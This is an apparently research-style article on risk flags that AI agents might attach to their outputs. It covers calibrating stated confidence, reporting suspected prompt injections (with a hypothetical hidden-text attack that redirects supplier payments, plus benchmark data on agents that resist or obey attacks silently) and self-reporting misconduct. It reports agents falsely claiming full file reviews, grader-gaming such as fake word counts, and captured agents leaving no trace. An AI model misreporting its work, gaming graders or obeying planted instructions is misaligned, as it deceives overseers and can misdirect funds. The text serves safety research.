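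These results count most against fields that allow work to proceed, and less against a short list of warnings that each have a defined response. Those warnings would also have no effect on a host that ignored them.

### Where the MCP interest group stands

The Model Context Protocol's Tool Annotations Interest Group is considering some of the same design choices. The *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, lists Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI as the group's leads. The group's open questions include whether to add annotations to tool responses or allow values that change between calls, and whether a few well-defined hints are better than a richer vocabulary. The questions were the same in late November.

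The group can only make recommendations, and the Model Context Protocol project's rules require a working group to sponsor any resulting proposal. The charter lists four drafts for discussion, including Morrow's scheme for hints that depend on a call's arguments. None of the four was on the project's list of accepted and final proposals as of 28 November.

SEP-1913, by Morrow and Reichel, is the draft closest to a risk flag. It would let a server attach labels to a result, including a `maliciousActivityHint`, and has rules for keeping sensitivity labels attached as data moves between agent sessions. If a developer wrapped the reader subagent as an MCP tool, the reader could set that hint to report its own suspicion. The draft has no similar hint for uncertainty.

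Practical work has been slow to appear. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, kapil8811 submitted a trial toolkit for SEP-1913 that includes a demo of preventing data leaks between agents. But in June, the README in the group's repository contained only a title, according to ecosyste.ms' *experimental-ext-tool-annotations* (2026).

The next MCP release is due on 30 March 2027. Accepted proposals must be final and merged about two and a half months earlier to be included, so the four drafts are unlikely to be in that release. The roadmap includes a redesign of the tool result format, which could be a chance to add response labels, but the working group responsible for it is still forming.

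## Flags for uncertainty

If the reader can't tell whether supplier C's price is per drum or per pallet and picks one, the flag's `probability` field must give the harness the likelihood that the choice is wrong. Researchers have four main ways of estimating this likelihood, and some require much more access to the model than others.

### Four ways to get a number

The simplest way to get an uncertainty flag is to add an instruction to the prompt asking the model to write a confidence number next to its answer or action. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had web-research agents state a confidence from 0 to 100 with every tool call. They also tried putting the number in separate tags and asking for it in a separate model call after each step, and saw the same overall pattern. This method works with any model, but the number is generated text like the rest of the output,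 so it need not match how often the model is right.

Another way to measure uncertainty is to sample several answers and see how much they disagree. If the harness gives the reader the same price list ten times and gets seven "per drum" answers and three "per pallet", the agreement is 70%. Better versions first group answers by meaning, so that "$140 a drum" and "140 dollars per drum" count as one. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) also uses past questions with known answers to work out how far a user can trust the most common answer, though it tests only models answering single questions. Ten samples use ten times as much compute as one, and they won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Sampling also doesn't suit agents whose actions can't be safely repeated, such as the payment agent.

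A harness can also read token probabilities. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the harness can record the probability of each token that the model actually output. A common summary of *n* such probabilities is perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a perplexity of about 1.41, where 1 means complete certainty. These probabilities might show whether the analyst favoured supplier C by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1. But they also reflect uncertainty about wording, such as whether to write "per drum" or "a drum". *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses signals from the whole run instead of only the final answer, because a choice made with low confidence early on can lead to a wrong result given with high confidence.

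The last method is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) built one for agents that write shell commands, database queries and Python. They ran the agents on tasks with known outcomes and saved the final-layer activations at the end of each action. They averaged these over the run, compressed the average to 64 numbers and fitted a simple statistical model to predict success from them.

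Across three models and three kinds of task, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for average token probability and 0.58 to 0.80 for the whole-run method from *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. Once trained, the probe should add less than 0.05 milliseconds per action. But Mammen and colleagues used small, older open models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters and did not compare the probe with simply asking the model.

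### What an outside orchestrator can use

An orchestrator that reaches a subagent through another company's interface usually gets text and little else.

| Method | What it needs | Can an outside orchestrator use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | An instruction and a place for the number | Yes |
| Sampling | Several runs of the same task | Yes, if repeating the task is safe and worth the cost |
| Token probabilities | An interface that returns them | Only with some models |
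| Probe on activations | The model's internals and past runs with known outcomes | No, unless whoever runs the model sends the score |

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) argues that asking is therefore the only practical method for most commercial models, because sampling at every step is too slow and expensive. That seems too strong for a single important decision, where a few extra runs of the analyst might cost less than a phone call.

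Asking agents how confident they are works better than some alternatives. Li and colleagues tested five open-weight models on three benchmarks of hard research questions. The confidence the agents stated with their final answers had a mean AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC for perplexity at the last step ranged from 0.48 to 0.85, depending on the model and the benchmark. For two of the models, they also measured agreement across eight runs of each task, and stated confidence beat every measure of agreement on two of the three benchmarks.

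If the reader's operator puts a probe score in the `probability` field, the receiver gets a monitor's reading rather than a self-report. A standard would need to record which method produced the number, since the two can fail for different reasons.

### Estimates before, during and after coding tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested asking agents about their uncertainty on realistic programming work. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent changes an existing software project and tests determine whether it succeeded. The average task requires changes to 107 lines across about four files.

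A second agent, built on the same model, then estimated the chance of success. It could read the project's files but could not run the tests. Before the work began, it saw only the task and the existing code. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it saw the run so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished change, called a patch. In a variant of this last condition, it was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

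| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before (95% interval) | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
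| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

All the estimates are far too high. The raw numbers had worse Brier scores (lower is better) than always guessing the model's true success rate. The best score under any method was 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude, while the constant guess would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

The estimates also ranked tasks weakly. Each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so the intervals are wide, and only one (Claude looking for bugs) lies entirely above chance. For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than estimates made after it, but no difference was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the reviewer. In one case, an agent put a task's chance of success at 45% beforehand because it could not look up the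 exact name of a browser setting. The reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a sensible-looking patch, but the patch failed.

Estimates made during the work were no better as a warning. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%, but confidence fell about as much on successes as on failures. Claude's fell slightly further on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). A harness that flagged every drop in confidence would have flagged 97% of Claude's runs. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

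Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped in some cases. On a patch for the OpenLibrary website, the ordinary reviewer saw a neat one-line addition and estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and estimated 25%, and the patch did fail. For Claude and Gemini, the instruction lowered estimates more on failed patches than on successful ones, although the difference could be chance. For GPT, it lowered estimates on failed and successful patches by about the same amount, 12 and 11 points, so it did little to help tell them apart.

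### When a confidence figure becomes informative

Kaddour and colleagues' result from asking after the work seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' AUROC of 0.85. One difference is that Li and colleagues asked the agent that had done the work, with the run still in its context, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a fresh agent that saw only the patch. The tasks may also matter, since a research agent can often confirm an answer by opening another page. However, Li and colleagues also tested three models on command-line tasks, where final confidence still had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87. This gives some support to self-reports over a second opinion from the same model, but neither study compared the two on the same runs.

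The studies agree more about doubt in the middle of a task. Halfway through the research runs, none of the measures that Li and colleagues tracked had a mean AUROC above 0.60. They attribute this to agents repeatedly changing direction. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, 87% of runs changed search strategy at least once, and low confidence in an abandoned strategy indicates little about the final answer. On command-line tasks, where earlier actions have lasting effects and agents switch less, confidence at the halfway point did better, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78.

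In a tougher test, with runs of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues compared agents' stated confidence with a baseline that used only the step number. Stated confidence did not consistently outperform the baseline.

### Recalibration on past outcomes

If a model is reliably overconfident, a developer can correct its numbers using its record. Suppose the factory looks back over 100 of the analyst's comparisons:

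| Analyst stated | Comparisons | Right | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 70% | 40 | 12 | 30% |

The average stated confidence was 82%, but only 36% of the comparisons were right. The harness now converts a stated confidence of 90% to 40%, and 70% to 30%. On these comparisons, this reduces the calibration error from 46 percentage points to zero.

The AUROC is 0.55 both before and after the correction, because the same 60 answers rank above the same 40. A harness that accepted everything above 80% would previously have accepted 60 answers, 36 of them wrong. With the corrected figures, it accepts none. This is safer, but the harness still cannot tell the 36 right answers from the 64 wrong ones.

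Platt scaling also corrects the stated figures, using a smooth curve fitted to past outcomes. As long as the curve always rises, the order of the scores doesn't change. Kaddour and colleagues applied it to the estimates GPT gave after doing the work, and the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The ranking remained poor, with an AUROC of 0.58. When ranking is that weak, most well-calibrated estimates must be close to the overall success rate, which was 35%. Having GPT look for bugs reduced the error only to 0.30 and cost more than twice as much per task as an ordinary review.

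A correction also has to be set separately for each model. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success before starting command-line tasks. On the easier of two benchmarks, the average estimate was 13 percentage points too high for GLM-5.2, a large open model, and 22 and 38 points too high for two small ones. On the harder benchmark, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. The amount to subtract from a model's estimates was therefore similar on both benchmarks but differed between models. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

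The error in an agent's estimates also depends on the stage of the work. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude's estimates were 31 points too high a quarter of the way through and 10 points too low at three-quarters.

Better ranking requires new information or a different model. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training that rewards an agent's stated confidence according to how the task turns out. In text-based simulations, a 7-billion-parameter model became better at predicting early which tasks it would fail, without succeeding less often. It did not clearly improve at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail. Results on a shopping benchmark were inconclusive. In the purchasing pipeline, such training might help the reader recognise confusing price lists, but not the particular occasions when it misreads one.

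### Separating the causes of doubt

A single confidence figure can be low because the work is hard or because the request is vague. In a solvent purchase, for example, if the price list is ambiguous, the reader should check it again. If the purchasing manager never specified a grade, rereading the list won't help, and the agent should ask the manager.

Matsnev had agents score, at every step, how incomplete the request was and how confident they were in their next action. If the incompleteness score reached 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification. He tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and GLM-4.7, on shopping tasks and simulated household chores, after removing details from half of the requests.

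Using the two numbers instead of a single confidence figure improved the agents' decisions about when to ask on nearly every combination of model and task, but by very different amounts. On the shopping tasks, the share of vague requests that GLM-4.7 asked about rose from 30% to 83%, and 69% of its questions were about requests that really were vague. GPT-5.1's share rose only from 9% to 11%. The new instructions also defined a vague request in detail and made asking compulsory, so part of the gain may come from clearer instructions rather than the second number.

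Extra reporting may also distract from the work. Across all models and benchmarks, the average success rate was 28.6% with one reported number and 27.0% with two. Matsnev attributes this to a limited reasoning budget, but he ran each task only once per method, so a gap this small could be partly chance. The confidence figures remained too high for every method. Matsnev concludes that they are useful for ranking but need recalibrating before a developer can read them as probabilities.

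### Newer models and longer tasks

Many of these numbers come from models that developers have since replaced. Kaddour and colleagues used models available by February 2026, Matsnev used models of a similar age, and Mammen and colleagues used older ones. The exact figures may not apply to today's models, so it matters whether the pattern has changed.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model rated its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on a benchmark of customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, a set of open-ended tasks involving web browsing and files, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones. On tasks like GAIA's, newer models' confidence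 ratings are therefore closer to their actual success rates on average, but no better at showing which answers to check.

Agents also overestimate their own scores on long scientific tasks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach et al., 2026) gave agents 5 to 20 minutes to find and operate a specialist model, such as one that predicts how RNA folds. In some runs, the agents had to predict their answer's score. Three sizes of Qwen3.5 were overconfident on average, and the smallest was the most overconfident. Claude Sonnet 5 was better calibrated than the largest Qwen model.

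Telling the agents to verify their work had little effect. Even under the strictest instructions, only 22% of runs checked the answer against a reference, up from 19% with no instruction, and about three-quarters checked only its format. Giving the agents a tool that scored the answer roughly tripled the share of reference-based checks and sharply reduced the overestimates, but the tool had access to the correct solutions, which a real pipeline would lack. Giving the agents a full recipe for the task also made their predictions much more accurate.

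In the newest study, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests on the same software project, with hidden tests after each one. They also asked five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, for yes-or-no verdicts on whether finished code was correct. The verdicts were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. The models did not know who had written the code and gave no graded ratings, so the result doesn't measure how well a graded self-report would rank an agent's outputs. But it gives no reason to think that newer models have solved the problem Kaddour and colleagues found.

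### Choosing what to check, and what to accept

The evidence supports using an agent's confidence to decide which finished work to check first. In Li and colleagues' research tasks, about 62% of all answers were wrong, compared with about 88% of those with a final confidence below 90%. A person with time to check only some answers would find more mistakes by starting with the low-confidence ones. Li and colleagues also found that restarting a task when final confidence was low worked better than interrupting the agent midway. The evidence is weaker for letting an agent's doubts about a request trigger a question to the user, because the benefit varied so much between Matsnev's models.

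Accepting everything above a threshold is much riskier. At the average rates Li and colleagues reported, a harness with a 90% threshold would accept about 465 of 1,000 answers, and nearly a third of those would be wrong. The results for coding were worse. In Kaddour and colleagues' ordinary reviews, 72% of the failed patches got an estimate of at least 70%. Even if every successful patch had also got an estimate that high, nearly two-thirds of the accepted patches would have failed. Recalibration would correct the estimates, but no threshold could separate successful patches from failed ones with the same estimate.

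In a pipeline, later agents build on whatever the harness accepts. Cuadron and Gupta found that a request failed about twice as often when it started from code with an undetected mistake. An outside check can help even if it gives little detail. Telling the agents only that verification had failed, and giving them one chance to repair the code, raised the share of chains they completed from 51% to 59%. The factory could add a similar check with a few lines of ordinary code that compare each price per drum with the last invoice. This could catch a pallet price entered as a drum price even when the reader's stated confidence was 99%.

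## Flags for suspected prompt injection

Someone put the white text on supplier C's page deliberately, to move money unnoticed, whereas an ambiguous price list is an accident. The attacker gains whenever the reader fails to report the text. A good average score for injection flags can therefore mislead if the reader reports the attacks that fail but not the ones that work.

### From reading to reporting

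To warn the rest of the pipeline, the reading agent must process the hostile text, recognise it as an instruction from someone without authority, decline to follow it, and report it in a field that the receiver checks, and each of these steps can fail separately.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, collected injections from real websites and found about 70% of them in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as headers and code comments. A model that receives only the visible text can neither flag these injections nor follow them.

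To recognize a prompt injection, an agent has to do more than spot an instruction. Supplier pages are full of legitimate instructions to buyers, such as a request to quote the order number with a payment, and they normally include account numbers. The agent has to work out that the factory never gave the writer of a particular line any say over where the factory's money goes.

A model can also detect an attack and fail to act on it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites a result by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The result covers 634 turns in which a probe on the model's activations correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still took an action that did nothing to defend against it. In another 31%, it didn't discuss the risk. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure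 in Hidden States* (Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that even models without assistant training carry an internal trace of having read an injection. Later training seems to connect that trace to safe behaviour only partly.

Researchers rarely measure whether operators hear about the attacks a defence blocks. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers should judge defences partly on this. In one of its tests, a small Llama model read the injected text in 41 of 43 attacks and obeyed none of it, but that result doesn't show whether the operator would have learned of any of the attacks.

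### Resisting in silence

In *AgentCanary*, a security benchmark published in June, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored whether agents noticed a prompt injection separately from whether they resisted it. They ran 12 models as agents with working tools in an isolated environment. In 181 of the 496 tasks, the user makes a harmless request, such as summarising an email, but the material the agent has to read contains a hostile instruction.

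A judge model read the record of each run and gave the agent separate scores between 0 and 1 for avoiding harm, for recognising the attack and responding sensibly, and for finishing the user's task. Li, Wang and colleagues counted a run as unsafe if the first score was 0.5 or lower, and as aware if the second was at least 0.7. The table shows five of the models under two wordings of the attack, one telling the agent to ignore its instructions and one presenting the hostile request as important.

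| Model | Unsafe ("ignore") | Aware ("ignore") | Unsafe ("important") | Aware ("important") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.6% | 40.3% | 0.0% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.9% | 2.8% | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.6% | 15.5% | 24.9% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.2% | 69.1% | 39.2% | 39.2% |

GPT-5.4 caused no harm under either wording, but it showed awareness in fewer than a third of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly as safe and hardly ever showed awareness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed the most awareness of all 12 models under the "ignore" wording, yet it had more unsafe runs than most of them. Under the "important" wording, it showed less awareness and had many more unsafe runs.

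Li, Wang and colleagues call the safe but unaware pattern "silent obedience" and expect it to be brittle, because a model that doesn't recognise the attack may fail when the wording changes. The jump in Qwen3.5-397B's unsafe runs, from 0.6% to 24.9%, supports this. But a model that noticed the attack and didn't mention it would also score low on awareness, because the judge saw only requests, tool calls, results and replies.

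The two cases have the same effect on a pipeline. Suppose the factory uses GPT-5.4 as its reader and a cheaper model as its analyst. The reader ignores the white text and passes on the price with a link to the page. The analyst opens the link to check the delivery terms. GLM-4.7-Flash, the weakest model in the benchmark, had unsafe outcomes in 20% to 37% of such runs, depending on the wording. The reader's record would have contained no warning for the analyst or the harness.

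The benchmark gave agents no field for reporting an attack, so its awareness scores do not measure flagging. With such a field and an instruction to use it, the models might have reported more.

### How rarely agents name an injection

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on longer technical jobs, such as fixing bugs and deploying software. The agents worked through a command line, and the hostile text appeared in files, file names, archives or the output of their commands. The benchmark combines 40 tasks with 56 attacks, and 19 models produced 26,220 runs without any defence. A judge model found that the attack had compromised the agent in 19.6% of runs, averaged across models. No model explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of its runs.

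An orchestrator also can't treat a stopped task as a report of an injection, because an agent may stop without having noticed one. In an earlier snapshot of 37,836 runs, the judge labelled 100 as refusals, and in 98 of those the agent didn't complete the user's task. Nguyen and colleagues found that some agents had stopped because they lacked a permission or because the test environment had broken. Others had stopped because they believed a fake business rule or error message that the attacker had planted. If the attacker only wanted to disrupt the work, those refusals were successful attacks.

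Nguyen and colleagues found 14 runs in which the agent explicitly recognised the injection, 13 by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one by Claude Haiku 4.5. In one run, Sonnet was writing documentation when it read a planted request to open remote access to the machine. It called the request a social engineering attempt, refused to comply and went back to the documentation.

The judge gave all 14 runs no credit for the user's task, but this probably isn't good evidence that reporting an injection hurts task performance, since a spending cap cut many of Sonnet's runs short. The count of 14 is also not a reliable measure of how often agents report injections, because it comes from the runs that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed, and the judge's instructions allowed it to label an agent that named an injection and carried on as simply "not compromised". AgentCanary reports higher awareness, but its judge graded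 recognition directly, so the two benchmarks don't contradict each other.

Even Sonnet's clear warning was in the reasoning it wrote before its next command, where a person reading the log would find it but a harness checking for a `risk_flag` would not.

The most effective prompt-only defence that Nguyen and colleagues tried tells the agent to follow only the original task and reminds it after every command to ignore instructions in the output. On a set of tasks where agents were especially vulnerable, this reduced successful attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%. However, it may not make reporting more common, because the added text never asks the agent to tell anyone about the instructions. It would be useful to know whether adding a sentence that asks for a flag weakens the defence.

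### The captured reporter

A model is least likely to flag a prompt injection that has taken control of it. The attacker may have instructed it not to, but often that isn't necessary, because a model that mistakes the planted instruction for part of its task has no reason to flag it.

In INFUSE, GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as prerequisites and carried them out alongside the user's task. An orchestrator would then have received a finished task with nothing visibly wrong. The judge found GPT-5 compromised in 26.3% of runs, yet it completed the user's task in 94.3% of all its attacked runs.

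Agents' final answers often omit the attack too. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, tested four older models and found that 50% to 83% of successful attacks using one common type of injection left no trace in the final answer. The answer tends to describe whatever the agent did last, which is often the user's original task. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, just one attack on the frontier models succeeded, and the agent reported only that it had done what the user asked.

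Gupta and Tembey tested five methods that read a model's internal state, measuring how well each separates attacks from harmless inputs. For two open models, they compared 2,000 attacks with 1,000 harmless inputs and sorted the attacks by whether the model had obeyed. The table gives the AUROC for three of the methods.

| Method | What it looks for | Qwen3.6: failed attacks | Qwen3.6: successful attacks | Gemma 4: failed attacks | Gemma 4: successful attacks |
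|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Signs that the input contains an injection | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| J-lens | Concepts that the model could put into words | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the user's instruction | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

The J-lens is the closest of these to a self-report, because it picks up what the model is in a position to say. On Gemma 4, it did little better than chance on the attacks that succeeded. Being hijacked may suppress the model's recognition of an attack, or the successful attacks may have looked less like attacks, making them harder for both the model and the J-lens to detect. Gupta and Tembey can't separate these explanations, but in either case the pages the J-lens misses are the dangerous ones.

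Suppose that 20 of 100 poisoned pages would capture the reader, and that the reader flags every page except those 20. Its overall miss rate is only 20%, and its flags may protect other agents that open the other 80 pages. But every time the reader is captured, its record arrives without a warning. A detector with the same miss rate, but whose misses were unrelated to whether an attack works, would flag 16 of those 20 pages on average.

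The effect isn't absolute. Qwen3-8B often recognised a risk and went ahead anyway, and a model that does this might still fill in a flag if the format asked for one. To test this, a benchmark would have to report flag rates separately for successful and failed attacks.

### What a separate classifier can and can't catch

A classifier reads the same page as the reader agent but doesn't carry out the purchase. An injection might make it return the wrong label, but can't make it pay anyone or rewrite the reader agent's record. OpenAI's `malicious_instructions` check appears to work this way.

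Some evidence suggests that classifiers' misses are spread more evenly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared the attacks that two production detectors caught with those they missed, using two small models as targets. The missed attacks succeeded 39% to 44% of the time and the caught ones 37% to 46%, so the detectors were about as good at catching attacks that work as attacks that fail.

How well detectors work depends on how an injection is worded. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), detection based on text patterns catches about 92% of injections that openly tell a model to drop its instructions, but only about 37% of subtler ones that read like ordinary requests. Two detectors in *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) flagged 46% and 84% of ordinary injections, but at most 22% of planted text that imitated safety warnings from other users. In INFUSE, adding a general chat-safety classifier,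 Llama Guard or Qwen Guard, reduced successful attacks only from 58.2% to about 44%. A polite notice on supplier C's page that its bank details have changed might get past all of these detectors. The agent reading the page was sent to find a price, so it might recognize the notice as out of place.

Attention Tracker is another option for whoever runs the model, since it was strongest on the successful attacks that the J-lens missed. But an outside orchestrator can't use it, because it needs access to the model's internals.

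A monitor can also ignore the text and check the action. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's request to work out, before the agent starts, which tools the agent should call and where each value should come from. Ordinary code approves actions that match. A second model examines the rest and can approve the action, block it or ask the user. If the factory's plan took account numbers from its own list of approved suppliers, the intruder's number wouldn't match, whatever the page said about it. Attacks succeeded in 0.34% of runs on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for injections, and in 5.94% on a newer benchmark in which the correct action depends on what the agent reads during the task.

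Even SIEVE uses a self-report, because the second model also sees the agent's own justification for the action. An agent captured by an injection could write a misleading justification.

### Why most flags may be false

Suppose the reader opens 100,000 pages, of which 100 are hostile, and flags 80% of the hostile pages and 1% of the clean ones. It raises 80 correct flags and 999 false alarms, so 7.4% of its 1,079 flags are correct. This is well below the one in four in the earlier example, despite the lower false-alarm rate, because hostile pages are 20 times rarer here.

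The open web seems to have far fewer injections than this. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 0.8 per 100,000. At that rate, the same reader would raise about 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 pages, and only about one flag in 1,600 would be real. For half of its flags to be real, it could raise no more than six or seven false alarms per million clean pages.

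A search for known phrases misses injections that use other words, so the true rate is probably higher. But to reach the invented rate of 100 per 100,000, the search would have had to miss more than 99% of all injections. Many of the injections it found also pose no threat to a buyer. Across the whole collection, which includes pages from two other sources, the largest group is meant to make an AI system produce nonsense, and thousands more are meant to stop scrapers from reusing content or to expose bots. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections are meant to obtain secrets or a system's hidden instructions.

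Google scanned Common Crawl too and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Even if all injections had grown by that much, the rate would be only about 1.1 per 100,000. The archive leaves out most social media, where injections also occur.

Google also found that most of its first detections were harmless discussions of injections in research papers, blog posts and security articles. If models make the same mistake, an agent that reads security documentation will raise many more false alarms than one that reads price lists. A second check on each flagged page would help most where the two checks make different mistakes. In the invented example, an independent classifier with the same error rates would confirm 64 of the correct flags and only about 10 of the false ones, so 86% of the confirmed flags would be real. But 36 hostile pages would go unconfirmed,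 up from the 20 that the reader missed by itself.

The rate of prompt injection on the factory's suppliers' pages could be far above the average for the web, because an intruder who wants payments from purchasing agents will choose pages that those agents read. The factory could estimate the rate by having someone inspect a random sample of the pages its reader opens, including pages without flags.

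## Flags for harm and for the model's own misconduct

A risk-of-harm flag can be about the task, such as an order that would overfill the solvent store, or about the model's own conduct, such as paying an invoice twice. Misconduct also includes breaking instructions and cutting corners, as when the analyst is told to compare twelve offers and opens only eight.

A warning about the task can arrive before any damage, so the harness can hold the order. A report of misconduct comes after at least part of the work is done, so the harness has to redo or reverse something. Warnings about the task are also easier to get. Developers already train models to decline dangerous requests, and the refusal markers described earlier can record some of those objections. Admitting that it left four offers unopened also makes the analyst's comparison look worse, while flagging an oversized order doesn't, because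 the order's size isn't the analyst's fault.

### Why training can reward silence

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is usually a program or another model, and it may see little of the work. If it reads only the analyst's finished comparison, "compared all twelve offers" will probably score higher than "compared eight of the twelve", even if the first claim is false.

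Yang, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that such a grader rewards the report rather than the work. They cite a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from a judge model without making its predictions more accurate. Yang and colleagues also checked 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers. In 37% of them, at least one claim contradicted the agent's own records or went beyond what the records supported.

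*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files fitted into each model's context, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome for four of the models and for all twelve together.

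| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Left the gap out | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All twelve | 32.1 | 13.3 | 18.7 | 35.9 |

The test counted a file as opened if the agent saw a single distinctive line from it. Even by this lenient standard, about two-thirds of the reviews were incomplete, and 80% of those misled the reader. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention the files it hadn't opened, so a required field for unread files might help. Whenever Claude Opus 5 didn't mention unopened files, it also claimed a full review, so it might just make another false claim in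 that field.

Neither study shows that training rewards caused the false reports, and Smyth and colleagues avoid judging intent. A harness can catch this fault without the model's help by comparing its log of opened files with the list it assigned. A self-report is more useful for faults the log doesn't show, such as if the analyst opened all twelve offers but guessed the delivery charge for four of them.

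### How confessions work

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report such things, by giving the report a reward of its own:

1. The model answers the user. As usual, the reward for the answer depends on correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and other qualities.
2. A system message, which comes from the developer's software and not from the user, asks for a report on that answer.
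3. The model lists the instructions, constraints and objectives that applied, including unstated ones. It assesses whether the answer met each of them, and lists anything that was ambiguous or a difficult judgement call.
4. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness, accuracy and coverage of the uncertainties. That score trains only the report and never affects the reward for the answer.

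The report is a JSON object, so software can read it. The analyst's might look like this, with invented field names:

```json
{
  "objectives": [
    {"text": "Compare all 12 offers on total cost",
     "met": false,
     "why": "Guessed the delivery charge for 4 offers"},
    {"text": "Exclude suppliers without a safety certificate",
     "met": true,
     "why": "Checked the certificate in each offer"}
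  ],
  "uncertainties": ["Supplier F's price may exclude tax"]
}
```

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model can't count reliably, so it writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to convince the grader. In its confession, it marks the word-count instruction as not met.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to an anonymous tip line where the model can collect a reward for reporting itself and still keep whatever reward the misconduct earned. The paper argues that this can work even when the judge of the confession makes mistakes. Honesty has the higher expected reward as long as the judge accepts honest admissions more often than lies. For example, if an accepted report earns 1 point and the judge accepts 80% of honest admissions and 50% of false reports, honesty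 earns 0.8 points on average and lying earns 0.5.

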